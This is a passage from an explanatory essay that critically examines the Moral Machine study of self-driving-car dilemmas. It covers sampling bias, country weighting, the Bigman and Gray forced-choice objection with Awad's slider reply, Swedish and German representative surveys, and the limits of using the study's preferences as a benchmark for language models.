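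The countries fall into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern contains many East Asian and Islamic countries, and the Southern contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young is weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern, which also has the weakest preference for sparing humans over pets.

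To check the result, the researchers divided the countries into nine clusters and compared these with the nine groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard map of world cultures. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. The match is imperfect because the cluster with the US, Britain and Canada also contains Vietnam and Tunisia.

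The researchers also compared the countries' results with other measures, using Spearman's ρ, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1:

| Country measure | Moral Machine result | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Preference for more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from the US across all nine AMCEs | 0.49 | 72 |
| Individualism | Preference for the young | 0.43 | 87 |
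| Economic inequality | Preference for higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| GDP per person | Preference for legal crossers | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Preference for legal crossers | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Preference for females | 0.29 | 104 |

Random clicking would not produce these patterns, so they are good evidence that the site measured real differences between visitors from different countries. Awad and colleagues go further, saying that the correlations support the platform's external validity "despite the self-selected nature of our sample."

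But correlations cannot show whether the AMCEs are the right size. Suppose the true AMCEs for age in three countries are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and self-selection adds 0.15 to each. The estimates would be 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, but the countries' ranking and every correlation with it would stay the same. The z-scores would not change either, because subtracting the average country's value removes the shift. The clusters and correlations would therefore not reveal even a large overstatement of the preference for the young if it were the same in every country.

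Comparisons between countries are safer, but only if selection works in much the same way in each, and it may not. Awad and colleagues write in their supplement that high-status people may be overrepresented in the sample, especially in countries with high income inequality, and that this could explain why visitors from those countries favored high-status characters more. The correlation between inequality and this preference might then reflect who visited the site, not what the population thinks. The correlations with GDP and the rule of law could have the same problem, since wealth and institutions may affect who gets online.

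Sample size is another limit. The smallest country sample had 101 people. At the site's average of about 17 dilemmas each, they would have answered roughly 270 that focused on age, which gives the AMCE a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.10. On the researchers' charts, most countries' AMCEs for age fall roughly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the range of error for this one country is about as wide as the whole spread. The margin for the largest country sample is less than 0.002, yet the clustering treats the two estimates alike. Random noise usually weakens a correlation, so small samples are a bigger problem for claims about single countries than for the overall patterns.

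### Three ways to weight countries

The worldwide AMCEs depend on how many people from each country visited. Awad and colleagues discuss this choice and two alternatives, which are giving every country the same weight and weighting countries by population. Consider an invented example with three countries. Country A has 400,000 visitors, 330 million people and an AMCE for age of 0.55. Country B has 10,000 visitors, 1.4 billion people and an AMCE of 0.40. Country C has 1,000 visitors, 600,000 people and an AMCE of 0.45. The combined AMCE is about 0.55 when countries are weighted by visitors, 0.47 when they are weighted equally and 0.43 when they are weighted by population.

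| Weighting | A's weight | B's weight | C's weight | Combined AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By visitors | 97% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.55 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.47 |
| By population | 19% | 81% | 0.03% | 0.43 |

Awad and colleagues call each option justifiable but open to criticism. Weighting by visitors makes sense if the visitors are the population of interest. Otherwise, a country's weight depends on news coverage and the choice of languages. Equal weights give Luxembourg as much influence as China. Population weights let a few very large countries dominate, and in the example, 10,000 visitors represent 1.4 billion people. Equal weights and population weights also both assume that a country's visitors resemble its other residents.

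The natural way to describe the average person is to weight countries by population, while equal weights better describe the typical country, since each country makes its own traffic laws. The published figures describe neither the average person nor the typical country. However, no choice of weights could reverse the strongest preferences, because the values for species, number and age are positive in every country on the researchers' charts.

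### The caveat about policy

The advice not to treat the data as the final word is sound, but the 2018 paper does not always follow it. It includes two claims about how the public feels, which a self-selected sample cannot establish. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving had left open whether cars should sacrifice a few people to save many, and Awad and colleagues write that programming cars to do so would have "strong public agreement." The commission had also ruled out distinctions by age, and the researchers predict a "strong backlash" that will "inevitably occur" when a self-driving car sacrifices children.

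Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) were more critical in their letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. A regulator could still use the results as a sign that a rule might be unpopular, but not to estimate how many people would object.

### What people choose when equality is an option

Another objection is that every dilemma made visitors favor one group, so nobody could say that a car should ignore gender or age. A better sample would not have answered this objection. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether the missing option mattered.

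For their first study, they recruited American and British samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, although older people were slightly underrepresented. After excluding 647 people who failed attention checks, they had 1,174 participants from the US and 1,178 from the UK. The participants answered general questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except species. About half, selected at random, had to choose which group the cars should kill and which they should save. The rest could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally.

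When participants had to pick a side, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every attribute except the number of people.

Bigman and Gray write that the forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results. For gender, the results match in direction but not in size. The Moral Machine's gender effect is smaller than its age effect, so visitors must have spared the female side in fewer than 74.5% of gender dilemmas. A likely reason for the gap is that even a slight preference can decide a question about gender alone, while a dilemma also has signals and a default course to consider.

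Even so, the match is some of the best evidence in favor of the Moral Machine's sample, because people much closer to a cross-section of two countries leaned the same way as the volunteers when they had to make a similar choice. The sample cannot explain the switch to equality, because Bigman and Gray assigned the answer options at random. The form of the question made far more difference than reweighting did in the US data.

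Their second study tested whether people liked the equal option because it did not mention killing. In the reworded option, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Among 843 Americans from an online panel, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. The first car's decisions would depend only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk. The second car's decisions would also depend on personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. But this choice bundled the personal features together, so a person who wanted cars to favor children but not the rich had no suitable option.

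Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that made visitors choose whether to spare Black or white people. They argue that the combined answers might reveal racial bias, but that this would not mean people want to share the road with cars that act on that bias.

### The reply and the sliders

Awad and colleagues reply that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. It was not, which shows that age influenced many choices, but this doesn't establish that visitors wanted cars programmed to consider it. A person could want cars to ignore age as a rule and still choose to save a child over an adult when one of them has to die.

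They also object to the first study's wording. The option to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds pleasant, but it could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill" both. They note that support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions in the second study, which used more neutral wording. This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, but the second study also used a different kind of sample, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

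The reply's main new evidence comes from a part of the Moral Machine that the team had not published. After a session, visitors who agreed to answer more questions saw nine sliders, one for each attribute. They could move each slider toward either group or set it at the midpoint to treat both equally. The results from 585,531 users were as follows:

- **Species, number, age and legality:** Answers leaned clearly in the same direction as in the dilemmas, and equality was not the most common answer.
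- **Staying on course, pedestrians, fitness and gender:** Equality was the most common answer, in line with the weak effects in the dilemmas.
- **Social status:** Equality was the most common answer, although visitors had favored higher-status characters in the dilemmas.

Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias about status that visitors would not want cars to act on. They therefore concede Bigman and Gray's point for status alone.

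The sliders are flawed because the site started each one at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on that user's earlier choices, instead of at the midpoint. These starting positions alone could have produced much of the pattern. If a user has a 74.5% chance of sparing the young in each of a session's two age dilemmas, the chance of sparing them both times is about 56%, and the chance of sparing each side once is 38%. With a weaker preference of 55% to 45%, about half of users would spare each side once. If the site relied mainly on those two answers, the sliders of users who spared each side once would start at or near the midpoint.

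More than 99% of users moved at least one slider, but they could have left the other eight alone. Awad and colleagues therefore made a second chart that counts, for each attribute, only the people who moved its slider (between 190,862 and 581,496). The pattern was the same. The second chart is convincing for users who favored equality, since they had to move the slider to the midpoint on purpose. It is less convincing for strong preferences, because a user could move a slider slightly and leave it on the same side. Random starting positions would have avoided this problem. The slider users were also self-selected.

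### Representative surveys in Sweden and Germany

In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of Swedes. They invited 2,500 members of a university survey panel, and 1,317 of them made 12,815 decisions in total. The respondents were 54% male and 49 years old on average, and they broadly matched the Swedish population in sex, age and education.

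The question was much narrower than the Moral Machine's. A rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can drive on and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians. Each respondent decided ten cases with one to five people on each side. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions, which differed only in the pedestrians:

| Pedestrians | Decisions that spared them | Passengers equal in value to one additional pedestrian | Passengers needed to outweigh a single pedestrian |
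|---|---|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% | 1.05 | 4.4 |
| Adults crossing on red | 61% | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Ten-year-olds crossing legally | 89% | 1.45 | 5.9 |

The last two columns come from a statistical model of the choices. In the first version, one more pedestrian counted about as much as one more passenger. But respondents were also generally reluctant to swerve, an effect equivalent to about 3.3 passengers. Together these add up to 4.4 passengers, so the average respondent would let four passengers, but not five, die to save one pedestrian.

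The survey supports the Moral Machine's findings on the direction of three preferences. Swedes favored children and were less likely to save people who crossed on red, and about two-thirds of their decisions saved the larger group when the groups differed in size. But they could not choose to treat everyone equally, so the results do not resolve Bigman and Gray's objection.

The strength of the preference for pedestrians is harder to reconcile. In Sweden, 78% of decisions spared adult pedestrians who were crossing legally, while the Moral Machine's preference for pedestrians is the second weakest of the nine preferences it measured. The results differ partly because sparing pedestrians in the Swedish survey always meant staying on course, so the 78% combines two preferences that the Moral Machine measured separately. But even a generous AMCE of 0.2 for pedestrians, plus 0.06 for staying on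 course, would imply that only about 63% of decisions spared pedestrians, if the effects add up. The rest of the gap could come from the sample, the scenario, or Swedish respondents having fewer other features to consider.

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports a representative German survey that is even less directly comparable, because it involved a risk of death rather than certain death. Participants positioned a self-driving car between two other road users, knowing that a smaller gap meant a higher chance of a fatal collision. On average, they moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, which fits the Moral Machine's preference for saving more lives. They also gave cyclists slightly more room than people in cars. Krügel and Uhl consider this consistent with the Moral Machine's weak preference for pedestrians, although the difference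 was not statistically significant when there was one person on each side. The survey did not test age, gender or status. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 people recruited passed two questions that checked their understanding, so the final sample may have been less representative than the original.

### Human preferences as a benchmark for language models

The sample's limits also apply to the language-model studies by Kim and colleagues and by Takemoto, which use the AMCEs as their human benchmark. A small distance from the AMCEs means that a model's choices resemble the average forced choices of people who visited a website in 2016 and 2017, with more weight on the countries where it was popular. It does not show that the model would treat people as the public wants. For example, a model that ignored gender would score worse for it, although 97.9% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment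 when given that option. Small differences between scores are also hard to interpret because the AMCEs vary so much between countries. A model with an AMCE of 0.55 for age would be 0.06 from the worldwide figure but could exactly match visitors from some countries.
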